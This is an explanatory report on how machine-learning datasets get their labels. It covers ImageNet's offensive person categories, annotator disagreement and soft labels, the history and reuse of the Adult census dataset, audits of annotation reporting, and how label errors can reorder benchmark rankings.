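ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, including 2,832 for kinds of people. *Excavating AI* (Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, 2019) describes a photo of a child wearing sunglasses that was labelled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", and one of a pregnant woman asleep on a plane that was labelled "snob".

Human workers had checked and approved these pictures. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), co-written by ImageNet's creator Fei-Fei Li, suggests several reasons why. The workers saw one category at a time, with its definition, and clicked on every picture they thought showed it. People tend to answer yes to such questions. Search engines also return the most distinctive pictures for a word, so a search for Bahamians brings up people in traditional costume, even though most Bahamians can't be identified as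 Bahamian from a photograph. ImageNet's makers required more workers to agree when a category was hard to picture, but with so many candidate images, some still got through.

To remove the bad categories, Yang and colleagues needed another round of labelling. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 categories that might cause offence. Online workers then rated the other 1,239 from 1 to 5 by how easily the word brings an image to mind, and the researchers recommended keeping only the 158 that averaged at least 4. "Cashier" averaged 4.20 and "bookworm" 3.77, so only "cashier" qualified. The researchers acknowledge that a word can be easy to picture without being easy to recognise in a picture. "Daughter" scored 5, although a photograph of a woman doesn't show that she is a daughter.

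They also trained a classifier on 143 of the categories, and some of its scores reflect the categories more than the classifier's ability. It reached 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because many of the images showed distinctive old artefacts instead of people. It got only 40% on "bridegroom", mainly because WordNet has two entries for the word with almost the same meaning, and the classifier confused them.

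Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, found that the cleaned version of ImageNet still contained 25,593 images from removed categories under other labels. Some pictures once labelled "cover girl" were now labelled "G-string". "Friend" and "stranger" were still categories, and every picture labelled "rapper" showed a Black man. Of the 65 models that Luccioni and Crawford surveyed, 20 came out after the cleaned version was released, and only one of those used it.

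This probably matters little for ImageNet's best-known scores, since only three of the competition's 1,000 categories were for people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). It matters more for models trained on the full collection, and for the people in the photographs, who never agreed to be included.

### From several answers to one label

Once the categories exist, annotators need instructions for applying them. Weber-Genzel and colleagues let their annotators choose more than one label, asked for a one-sentence explanation of each, and offered an "I don't know" option, which the annotators used 331 times. Requiring exactly one label would have turned some of this doubt into definite answers.

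Written instructions don't settle everything, either. In a study of data labeling in practice, published in 2021, Muller and colleagues found, according to Högberg and colleagues, that the meanings of labels were "malleable, changeable, and negotiable depending on who is applying them". They compare ground truth to the output of a social process, and argue that people sometimes have to negotiate to agree on what the data convey. On that view, changing a definition halfway through a project isn't necessarily sloppy. But a later user who sees only the final labels can't tell which ones people argued about.

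To find out whether annotators apply the categories in the same way, researchers have them label the same examples separately. The simplest measure is the percentage of examples on which they agree, but two people will often agree by luck, especially if one category is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance.

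Suppose two annotators each read the same 100 comments and mark 30 of them as toxic. Both call the same 20 comments toxic and the same 60 harmless, so they agree on 80. If they had assigned their labels at random in the same proportions, both would say "toxic" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of comments and "harmless" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means the annotators achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance.

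Correcting for chance agreement matters most when a category is rare. If two annotators each mark five of 100 comments as toxic, with no overlap, they still agree on 90, but their kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. However, a high kappa doesn't mean the labels are right, because two annotators who both take sarcasm literally can agree perfectly.

Most dataset makers reduce annotators' answers to one label, usually by majority vote. With five annotators, a comment that three people call toxic gets the same label as one that all five call toxic. Unless the makers also publish the individual answers, users can't tell a 3–2 vote from a 5–0 vote.

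Labels decided by majority vote are not all equally reliable. If 55% of the people who might have served as annotators would call a comment toxic, most members of a random panel of five will label it toxic about 59% of the time, so a second panel could easily reverse the label. If 95% would call it toxic, most of the panel will label it toxic 99.9% of the time.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) discusses one alternative to counting every vote equally, a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene that estimates the right answers and each annotator's reliability together. It starts from provisional answers, such as the majority vote, and uses them to estimate how often each annotator mistakes one category for another. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The method works well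 when a few annotators are careless, but it assumes that every example has one right answer, so a person who consistently reads jokes differently from the others will look unreliable.

Another option is to keep only the labels on which everyone agrees. *Mars Terrain Segmentation with Less Labels* (2022) describes AI4Mars, a dataset of photographs from the Curiosity rover. Volunteers labelled the training images, but a pixel in the 322 test images was labelled only if three experts agreed on it. Pixels without a label don't count towards the score. The remaining labels are probably very good. But if the experts disagreed mostly where sand shades into soil, the score leaves out the terrain that is hardest to classify.

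### When disagreement carries information

All of these methods treat disagreement as something to remove. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that some of it is worth keeping. A single right answer makes sense for a question like "Does this image contain a bird?", where people mostly agree, but less sense for whether a comment is toxic. Similarly, if someone is asked "Everything ok?" and replies "I'm just mad at my agent", an annotator could defend labeling the reply as either yes or no. Plank calls plausible differences of this kind **human label variation**, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention.

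There is decent evidence that such differences are common. Plank cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who had 50 people label each of nearly 500 inference examples and found plausible variation in at least 20% of them. Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that other researchers later collected 100 answers for each of about 3,000 examples with low initial agreement, and that the variation persisted for most of them.

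A dataset could record the share of annotators who chose each label, which researchers call a **soft label**, instead of a single label. If three annotators choose "toxic" and two choose "harmless", the soft label is 60% toxic and 40% harmless. A model can learn to predict these shares, and researchers can test it by comparing its predictions with them. Plank noted in 2022 that most papers proposing ways to learn from disagreement still tested their models against single labels.

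A more recent competition scored models entirely on how well they predicted disagreement among annotators. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 15 teams on four datasets. One task was to predict the soft label of each example, and the other was to predict each annotator's answer.

The largest dataset had 18,778 exchanges from Twitter and Reddit, and 506 annotators had judged whether the replies were ironic. For soft labels, the competition measured the distance between predicted and actual shares, with 0 for a perfect match. The best systems scored about 0.42, compared with 0.52 for always giving the most common distribution and 0.69 for guessing at random. When predicting individual annotators' answers, the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, only slightly better than the 31.6% error rate from always giving the most common answer.

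Systems did much better on the labels from Weber-Genzel and colleagues, with an error rate of 12% against 34% for the most common answer. The same four people labelled every example, so a system could learn each person's habits, and it could also use their written explanations. In the winning team's experiments, an annotator's earlier answers helped a great deal, but their demographic details hardly helped. Another team found nationality and ethnicity useful. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether a system could predict the answers of someone new.

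Soft labels have a weakness of their own when the panel is small. If three of five annotators call a comment toxic, the standard error on that 60% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{5}} \approx 0.22,$$

or 22 percentage points. The irony dataset had about five annotators for a typical exchange. A model that knew exactly how the whole population would split could still be a long way from the recorded shares. Scoring a model against soft labels therefore takes a different set of numbers as given, and with five annotators they aren't very precise.

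### Telling variation from carelessness

One objection to keeping all the answers is that some are careless. Plank agrees that some are, and considers separating errors from real variation an important open challenge.

Chew and colleagues offer a way to think about it that comes from survey research. They write the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}.$$

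Here $\mu_j$ is the true label, $\beta_j$ is error due to the difficulty of the item, $\rho_i$ covers the annotator's stable tendencies, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ covers momentary slips. An annotator without medical knowledge might twice reject a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures, which is a stable tendency. Another might correctly accept that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then wrongly reject it the next time out of tiredness. A larger panel helps average out slips, but it doesn't make an ambiguous sentence clearer. For tasks such as detecting hate speech, Chew and colleagues also give a version in which the true label can differ between annotators.

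Asking the same person twice helps distinguish a slip from a stable tendency, but it takes time and money. A cheaper method is to mix in questions with obvious answers. When Yang and colleagues collected ratings of how easy words are to picture, they included 20 such questions and discarded all the ratings of workers who did badly on them. This method catches people who aren't paying attention, but it doesn't show which answers to the difficult questions are mistakes.

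Weber-Genzel and colleagues went back to the same annotators at least a month after the first round. Each annotator saw all the unnamed labels and explanations for each example, including their own, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. If everyone who had chosen a label now rejected their own explanation for it, the researchers counted the label as an error.

In the newspaper example, the annotator who had chosen "entailment" and the one who had chosen "contradiction" each rejected their own explanation. That left "neutral", the most common answer, as the only correct label by this standard. But two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation for "contradiction", even though the person who wrote it no longer did.

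Across all 500 examples, the annotators rejected 221 of their own 1,933 explanations, or 11%. As a result, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were counted as errors. Removing the rejected explanations raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that works for several annotators. When the researchers instead kept only the explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, agreement rose to 0.69. Some of that second increase is automatic, because discarding answers that colleagues reject tends to leave the ones they share.

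The results partly support both sides of the argument. Annotators made many errors, but an average of 1.5 labels per example survived their own review. The proportions won't hold for every dataset, since these examples came from a set that earlier annotators had disagreed about. Some annotators may also have changed their minds because their colleagues were persuasive, rather than because they had spotted a mistake.

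Error may explain less of the disagreement when annotators are asked what they prefer. Chatbot developers use preference datasets, in which annotators choose the better of two answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two such datasets that found disagreement in over 30% of the examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. The major public preference datasets still record only one judgment per comparison, either from a single annotator or from a consensus.

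### When the annotators are experts

For medical images, dataset makers often turn to specialists. Högberg and colleagues describe experienced neurologists who spent hours painting regions onto images of brain slices so that researchers could treat the painted areas as the true ones. But specialists disagree with one another, and a radiologist may assess the same scan differently the second time. Hospitals can also use the same diagnostic label differently, which adds variation when a dataset combines their records.

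Högberg and colleagues describe a 2021 study of AI in a medical setting, in which Lebovitz and colleagues reported that the ground truth included what clinicians know but not how they use it. A scan might be labeled "malignant", for instance, with no record that the radiologist compared it with an older one or asked for a second opinion. A model can match such labels closely and still be less useful in a clinic than its score suggests.

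Disagreement among experts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Högberg and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Stutz and colleagues as warning that ambiguous labelling in dermatology could lead to overestimates of accuracy and put patients at risk. Suppose five dermatologists label 100 photographs of rashes, and for each photograph three say eczema and two say psoriasis. The majority label is always eczema, so a model that always answers "eczema" scores 100%. But if the share of votes matches the probability of each diagnosis, the model is right for only about 60 of the patients.

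### Labels made by models

Experts are slow and expensive, and ordinary annotators cost money too, so some dataset makers use a language model to label the data. FineWeb-Edu, for example, used Llama 3.

Models can also look for mistakes in human labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether various systems could identify labels their annotators later withdrew. GPT-4 did best, well ahead of methods designed to find label errors, but it did worse than people. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models may well do better. *EVADE* (2025) examines whether language models can take over both rounds of the procedure, by writing explanations for labels and then judging whether those explanations are valid. It cites earlier work in which model-written explanations were about as useful as human ones for approximating the distribution of people's answers. However, a model that does both jobs may approve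 its own bad explanations.

A more serious problem arises when model-made labels become the ground truth for testing other models. Suppose a labelling model answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. Model A answers all 100 correctly, so it matches 90 of the labels. Model B was trained on the labelling model's output and makes the same 10 mistakes, so it matches all 100. The benchmark ranks B above A, although A is better. More questions of the same kind wouldn't help, because B would repeat the labelling model's mistakes on those too.

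If B had instead made 10 mistakes on other questions, it would match only 80 labels, and A would rightly score higher. The ranking goes wrong when the labels and the model being tested share errors, which is more likely if one model learned from the other or both learned from similar text.

Human labels can cause the same problem. Högberg and colleagues point out that it is hard to use human answers to test a model that is supposed to outperform humans. Such a model loses a point whenever it is right and the annotators are wrong, and a model that has learned the annotators' mistakes gains a point for repeating them.

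Researchers can sometimes avoid relying on anyone's opinion for a label by adding the thing to be labelled themselves. Some have inserted artificial cancer nodules into real lung scans, so they know exactly where those nodules are. But a good score on these scans shows only that a model can find artificial nodules, which may be easier or harder to see than real ones.

A cheaper way to check model-made labels is to have people label a sample independently. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did this and found signs that Llama had scored web pages too generously.

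## Why researchers reuse datasets without examining them

Most researchers never choose categories or settle disagreements between annotators, because they use a dataset somebody else has finished. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, randomly sampled 200 machine-learning papers from 2013 to 2018, in fields from medicine to the humanities. Of the 103 that relied on human labels, 58 took all those labels from existing datasets. In learning analytics, which studies data about students, *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) counted 172 open datasets in recent papers, of which 116 (67%) had already appeared elsewhere.

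### The common task method

The best reason to use a dataset that other people have used is that it lets researchers compare their results. Suppose one team reports that its program recognises speech with 92% accuracy on recordings the team made in a quiet office, and another reports 85% on recordings from a busy street. Nobody can tell which program is better without running both on the same recordings.

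Early research on speech and translation by computer had this problem, and its sponsors lost patience. In 1966 a committee chaired by John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, gave the US government a discouraging report on machine translation, and most of the funding ended. According to the linguist Mark Liberman, money returned in the 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, agreed to pay for work on speech and language if the teams it funded all attempted the same task. The teams got the same training data, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (also the source of MNIST's digits) scored their programs on test data the teams hadn't seen.

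This arrangement of one public dataset, one metric and open competition is known as the **common task method**. Liberman defends it partly on grounds of trust. A sponsor who can't judge a clever theory or an impressive demonstration can still read a score, and a team can't improve its score by describing its work well.

The statistician David Donoho argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024) that fields where researchers share their data, share their code and compete on public challenges advance much faster than others. Together, these practices create what he calls "frictionless reproducibility", in which anyone can rerun a published result, often within minutes, and start trying to beat it. He argues that this explains a good deal of the recent progress in AI. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht likewise credits data sharing and competitive testing with much of machine learning's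 success.

Researchers can point to practical successes. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) mostly criticizes such competitions, but it notes that one on mammograms led to MammoScreen, a product the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared for clinical use. MammoScreen still had to be validated on other data first.

Reusing a dataset saves work because researchers all accept the same premises, including that its labels are correct. A sceptic can check a claimed score by downloading the test set, running the model and counting how many of its outputs match the labels. Checking the labels themselves is more work, because the sceptic has to find, train and pay annotators, and may end up with a second set of disputed labels.

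Comparing scores on a shared dataset also gives researchers a reason to leave known flaws alone. If a researcher corrects 200 wrong labels in a popular test set, her model's score on the corrected version can't be compared directly with the published scores on the old one. She would have to rerun the earlier models, if she can get them, and then persuade others to use the corrected version. Using the flawed version avoids this work, and the comparison may still be fair as long as her rivals use it too. A field can therefore keep using a dataset that many of its researchers distrust.

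### How Adult lost its history

Adult, also called Census Income, is the clearest example of a dataset losing its history. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) calls it arguably the most studied benchmark dataset in machine learning. Each row describes one person from a 1994 US government survey, including their age, education, occupation, race and sex. The task is to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Researchers often use the dataset to test whether a model treats people differently by sex or race.

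Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted the data in the 1990s, while working on data mining and visualisation at the computer company Silicon Graphics. According to Högberg and colleagues, Kohavi said in 2025 that the original purpose was to demonstrate a program for visualising datasets. For a demonstration, it presumably didn't matter much exactly which Americans were included or where the income line fell.

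*Adult Census Income Dataset*, a copy of Adult on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and data, lists the rules that Kohavi and Becker used to get "reasonably clean records". They kept people who were over 16, worked at least some hours a week, had an adjusted gross income above $100 and had a survey weight above 1. Adult therefore includes seventeen-year-olds with jobs and leaves out everyone who worked no hours, and both choices matter in a benchmark.

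The $50,000 threshold also splits the sample unevenly. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a set of teaching materials, 24.1% of the people in the sample earned more than that, so a model that predicts "no" for everybody is right about 76% of the time. In the training file, about 31% of the men and 11% of the women earned more than $50,000. A $30,000 threshold would change the gap between men and women, and might change a model's score on a fairness test.

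Little of this reaches someone who uses the dataset today. On OpenML, another site for sharing data, the page for Kohavi and Becker's *adult* (2015) gives users a 1996 paper by Kohavi to cite, which is about improving a classification algorithm. The same page has the subject tags "Chemistry" and "Life Science". A second copy on the site, *adult-census* (2014), contains only the training data.

Loading the data takes even less thought than citing it. Becker and Kohavi's *Adult* (1996), the dataset's page in the University of California, Irvine (UCI) repository, supplies a line of code that downloads everything. Someone who opens the files by hand at least sees that they mark missing values with a question mark. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* warns that a common data-analysis program treats the question mark as another category alongside the real occupations, and reports no missing values,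 unless the user specifies what the mark means.

People who reuse Adult also make their own choices. The full dataset has 48,842 rows, 32,561 for training and 16,281 for testing. *FCx* (2026), which proposes a way to explain a model's decisions, used 32,561 rows, the same number as in the training file. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) used 46,033. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) started with 32,562 and had 26,904 left after removing duplicates.

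That last step, though routine, can change what a dataset represents. Adult includes a survey weight, which estimates how many Americans each row stands for. The researchers sensibly dropped it because it isn't a fact about the person, along with a column that repeated the education data. But different people can easily match on all the remaining columns, such as age, job and education. If the researchers looked for duplicates after dropping the weight, as the loss of 17% of rows suggests, they would have merged many such people into single rows. The remaining data would under-represent common kinds of people.

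All these papers call their data Adult. Their scores aren't strictly comparable, even though comparability was the main reason for sharing a dataset. The effect may be small in a given case, but a reader can't tell without rerunning the experiment.

New datasets also reuse Adult's categories. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* needed a task with three classes, so it split people earning $50,000 or less into two groups by education and kept those earning more as one group. *FCx* chose four datasets for their "consistent use in previous studies", and in three of them the label records whether somebody earns more than $50,000.

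Ding and colleagues traced the Adult dataset to its exact source in the census records, which nobody had documented, and rebuilt a larger version. In 2021 they published newer census datasets, which *Adult Census Dataset*, part of the documentation for the Fairlearn software library, describes as intended to replace Adult. But the income task in *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, which uses their 2018 data, still sets the threshold at $50,000. Because of inflation, $50,000 in 1994 was worth about $85,000 in 2018, so the same threshold separates different groups of people.

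Some users do examine Adult. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* ran a data quality assessment tool on it "despite the well-established consensus surrounding the Adult dataset", which suggests that the paper treats the check as optional. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) is more critical, and lists opaque data practices and the limitations of the most prominent datasets among the main obstacles to progress in fairness research.

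### A few datasets, used for many tasks

Adult is an extreme case of a general pattern. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied which datasets machine-learning papers used and where those datasets came from. Their sample, as Koch later summarised it, covered 43,140 papers from 2015 to 2020. Researchers working on the same task concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets, and they often borrowed datasets made for a different task. Across the field, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

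The concentration of research on a few datasets is partly a sign that the common task method is working, since results are comparable only if people use the same data. It also means that one flaw can affect many papers. Borrowing a dataset from another task is harder to defend as a way to keep results comparable, because a dataset that represents one task well may represent another badly.

A dataset can also influence what researchers study. *fairness and machine learning* (2021), the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes a dataset as part of how a problem is formulated, because in practice it determines which problem people solve. Reinke and colleagues found that 30% of the tasks in medical-imaging competitions concerned the brain. They think this is probably because large, open collections of brain scans have existed for a long time, rather than because patients most need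 help there.

Researchers use some datasets for purposes far from the original ones. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) discusses a dataset about diabetes among the Pima, an Indigenous people in the American Southwest. Researchers have used it thousands of times as a practice problem. The historian Joanna Radin traced how it got from a medical study to the UCI repository. Taking part in research had not significantly reduced diabetes or obesity in the community.

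Researchers may keep using a dataset even after it is withdrawn. *Data and its (dis)contents* describes one that went offline in June 2019 after reporting in the *Financial Times*. In 2020, copies and derived versions were still available, and researchers were using them in publications. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) found that the field had no standard procedure for retiring a dataset. A researcher who finds a copy may be unable to tell that the original is gone.

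### When nothing can replace the benchmark

Adult stayed popular after a replacement appeared. Florian Jaton has studied a cancer benchmark for which there was no replacement.

Tumours contain mutated proteins, and the immune system can recognise fragments of some of them, called neoantigens, and attack the cells that carry them. A vaccine made for one patient has to contain the right neoantigens, so researchers want a program that can identify them from a tumour's genetic sequence. To test such programs, they need to know which fragments provoke an immune response.

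A consortium called TESLA set out to make that benchmark. It gave many research teams the same sequencing data, and each team predicted which fragments the patients' immune cells would recognize. Laboratories then tested 608 of the predicted fragments against those cells, and the results became the labels.

Over the project's roughly four years, biologists' understanding of neoantigens and their methods for measuring an immune response changed somewhat. By the end, researchers had reason to question whether the labels identified the true neoantigens, but they used the benchmark anyway. According to Jaton, the effort that had gone into it and the field's need for a common reference outweighed the doubts, at least for the time being. Better labels would have required organising more laboratories and finding more tissue from patients.

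The people involved seem to have accepted a premise without fully believing it, in Bratman's sense. That seems reasonable, since they knew what the doubts were. The risk comes later, when someone who didn't follow the dispute downloads the labels without knowing about those doubts.

### Incentives

Researchers who reuse a dataset could look into how it was made, but they would get little reward for it. Koch and colleagues describe progress on a benchmark as a form of social capital, meaning that it helps researchers gain standing and lets others judge them. A paper that beats the best score on the Adult dataset has an obvious result. Researchers who spent the same months tracing the sampling rules of the survey behind it would probably find it harder to publish what they learned.

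Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues studied the consequences in *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), whose title quotes an interviewee. They spoke to 53 people building AI systems in India, Africa and the United States for purposes such as health and conservation. They looked for what they call data cascades, in which an initially unnoticed problem with the data causes further problems later. By their count, 92% of the interviewees had experienced at least one. The figure relies on people's recollections and the researchers' judgement of what counts as a cascade, so it doesn't measure how often projects fail. But it is good evidence that such problems are familiar to people who build systems for actual use, where mistakes in the data can affect patients or crops.

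For *The social construction of datasets* (2024), Will Orr and Kate Crawford interviewed dataset creators. The creators described limited resources, pressure to make datasets larger, and shortcuts in both compiling the data and judging its quality. They were also ambivalent about how far they were accountable for a dataset once other people had it. If users rely on creators to have checked the data, and creators aren't sure that this is their job, the data can easily go unchecked.

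Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers who describe the problems in their own work make it easier to attack. They admit that they were tempted to leave out how often their own annotators had disagreed. Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* that researchers may also keep new data private until they have published as many papers from it as they can.

Outside academic publishing, practitioners seem to have trouble keeping track of their assumptions. For *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who work with machine learning, and treated assumptions as premises in an argument, much as this report does. Practitioners often dealt with assumptions only when something prompted them to, and recorded them vaguely. The researchers chose participants for their relevant experience, and most came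 from richer countries, so the study is better evidence of how assumptions get lost than of how often they do.

### What audits of published papers found

Several teams have tested whether researchers pass on the history of their data by recording which details about labels appear in papers. Geiger and colleagues (2020) examined 164 papers on classifying Twitter posts, and 74 of those papers had produced new labels. Their 2021 study covered 200 papers from many fields, 45 of which had new labels. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Reinke and colleagues examined 458 tasks from 249 medical-imaging competitions held between 2018 and 2023.

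The table gives the percentage of papers or tasks for which each team found the information. The definitions differ, so small gaps between columns mean little.

| Detail | Twitter papers (74) | Papers from many fields (45) | Language tasks (2,667) | Medical-imaging tasks (458) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the annotators were, or how they were recruited | 76% | 58% | 90% | no comparable figure |
| Training for annotators | 15% | 16% | 19% | no comparable figure |
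| Instructions with definitions or examples, or full guidelines | 43% | 47% | 34% | 40% |
| A measure of agreement between annotators | 35% | 7% | 40% | 26% |

Papers report who did the labelling much more often than they report what a reader would need to judge the labels. The last row includes cases where only one person labelled each example, so nobody could have measured agreement. Among the Twitter papers that used several annotators per example, 70% reported a measure of agreement.

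Other details are often missing too. None of the 11 Twitter papers that used workers hired online reported what the workers were paid. In each of the two studies by Geiger and colleagues, 11% of papers with new labels linked to the data. In medical imaging, organisers adequately described how they split the data between training and testing for only 19% of tasks. A poor split can put scans from one patient in both sets and inflate the score.

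Some of the better figures overstate how much papers report. Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted annotators' expertise as reported for 86.5% of tasks, but that includes every task that Gemini classified as needing no special knowledge, about 40% of the total by their count. Papers actually described the annotators' level of expertise for about 47% of tasks.

These samples differ in how widely their results apply. The Twitter study covers one topic and mostly papers from a preprint server, so it is weak evidence about machine learning in general. The 2021 study is the best guide to applied work across the sciences because it drew at random from almost 26,000 papers, but its 58% figure for who did the labelling is based on only 45 papers and has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Kunilovskaya and colleagues chose papers with terms like "human evaluation" in the title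 or abstract, and warn that such papers may report more than most. Reinke and colleagues tried to include every competition from their period, and 30 observers consulted websites and design documents as well as papers. Their figures should therefore be close to accurate for medical-imaging competitions, but they don't cover medical AI as a whole.

The audits also depend on labels that people and models assigned by reading papers, which is hard. In the 2021 study, all the annotators gave the same initial answer only 48% of the time on average. They usually differed because some had missed a detail, and they then discussed every disagreement. Gemini's labels matched the final human labels about as well as individual annotators' labels matched one another.

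A more important limit of the audits is that they miss checks researchers made but didn't report. Researchers may train their annotators carefully and leave it out of the paper to save space, or because such training is standard in their field. Geiger and colleagues warn against treating their scores as a measure of rigour for this reason. The audits show only that readers usually can't examine how the labels were made.

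Reporting has improved, at least in research on language. Between 2018–2021 and 2022–2025, the share of tasks with accessible guidelines rose from 20% to 40%, the share with some training for annotators from 13% to 21%, and the share that mentioned whether annotators were paid from 38% to 63%. But the share that gave the number of annotators per example fell from 69% to 63%.

In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and annotation. Reporting of these details had already been rising steadily. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found a small step up that year and slower improvement afterwards, so the checklist had no large immediate effect. They suggest it may have formalised habits that were already spreading. It may also have helped conferences with weaker reporting catch up, since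 the differences between conferences shrank.

Someone reusing a dataset depends on what was reported about it in the year it came out. Geiger and colleagues assumed that a paper with borrowed labels has less need to describe them, because readers can look up the original. But this works only if the original contains the details, and later documentation schemes can't supply missing details unless someone still remembers them. Of the 103 papers in the 2021 study that relied on human labels, 40 never clearly stated that people had made them.

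## How wrong labels enter a benchmark score

Even if we can't find out how a dataset's makers chose its labels, we can check the labels and count the wrong ones. But we can't work out from the count alone how far off a published score is, because a wrong label can lower a model's score or, if the model makes the same mistake, raise it.

Let $e$ be the share of test items with wrong labels, $g$ the model's accuracy on the soundly labelled items, and $m$ the rate at which it matches the wrong labels. Its score is

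$$S = (1-e)\,g + e\,m.$$

A model that is always right has $g = 1$ and $m = 0$, so it scores $1 - e$. If 12% of the labels are wrong, it scores 88%, and any model that scores above 88% must match some of the wrong labels.

Suppose we score two models on this test. Model A is right on 95% of the correctly labelled items and matches 10% of the wrong labels. For Model B, the figures are 93% and 40%.

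| Model | Points from sound labels | Points from wrong labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 × 0.95 = 83.6% | 0.12 × 0.10 = 1.2% | 84.8% |
| B | 0.88 × 0.93 = 81.8% | 0.12 × 0.40 = 4.8% | 86.6% |

B scores 1.8 points higher than A although it is the worse model. It is less accurate on the correctly labelled items, and on the mislabelled ones it can be right at most 60% of the time, while A can be right as much as 90% of the time.

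B overtakes A when

$$e\,(m_B - m_A) > (1-e)\,(g_A - g_B),$$

which for these two models happens once more than 6.25% of the labels are wrong. If both models matched wrong labels equally often, the left side would be zero and A would stay ahead at any error rate. Its lead would only shrink, from 2 points to 1.76. So the usual defence of flawed benchmarks, that the flaws affect all models alike, amounts to assuming that $m$ is about the same for every model.

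Wrong labels also account for a larger share of lost points as models improve. A loses 15.2 points, 10.8 of them (71%) on wrongly labelled items. For a weaker model with $g = 0.5$ and the same $m$, the share is about 20%. Someone who studies a strong model's failures to find out what it can't do may therefore be looking mostly at mistakes in the labels.

### Why a model would match a wrong label

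If annotators only made random slips, $m$ would usually be low. With 1,000 categories, a slip of the mouse could land on any of 999 wrong ones, and a model would seldom pick the same one. (With only two categories, a model that gets a mislabelled item wrong always matches the label.)

Many labelling errors follow a pattern. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes an ImageNet photograph of a sidewinder, an American rattlesnake, labelled "Saharan horned viper". The two species look nearly identical to non-experts, and the researchers settled the question only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Workers who made this mistake on test images probably made it on training images too, since both came from the same kind of search. A model trained on those labels learns to call sidewinders horned vipers, and the test marks that answer correct.

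Researchers can also raise $m$ unintentionally if they try, say, twenty designs and keep the one with the best test score, because this favours designs that happen to reproduce the annotators' habits. A language model can also match a wrong answer because that answer appeared in its training data.

### Label errors in ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) made the best-known early measurement in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which examined ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they first used confident learning to pick out suspicious ones. In this method, a model predicts the labels of examples it wasn't trained on. The method uses these predictions to estimate how often each category is mistaken for each of the others, and flags the examples where the model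 most confidently predicts a different label.

Five online workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them for the two largest datasets. They chose between the recorded label, the model's suggestion, both and neither. If fewer than three workers chose the recorded label alone, the researchers counted that label as an error. By this rule, about half of the flagged labels were errors.

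The label error rates averaged 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches. MNIST had 15 errors among its 10,000 test images, and workers agreed on a different digit for ten of them. Since the best models' predictions differ from only about thirteen of MNIST's labels, most of those differences could be due to wrong labels.

The rate of wrong labels for ImageNet was 5.8%, but this was an underestimate because the researchers checked only flagged images. When experts reviewed a sample of the unflagged ones, they rejected 16% of the labels, which suggests a total closer to 20%. However, more than half of those rejections were for images that showed the labelled object and another one from ImageNet's list. The label is incomplete in such cases, but many people wouldn't call it wrong.

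Correcting the labels left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models essentially unchanged. The ranking changed much more when Northcutt and colleagues looked only at the images with a clear correction. On these images, NASNet, a large model, fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first.

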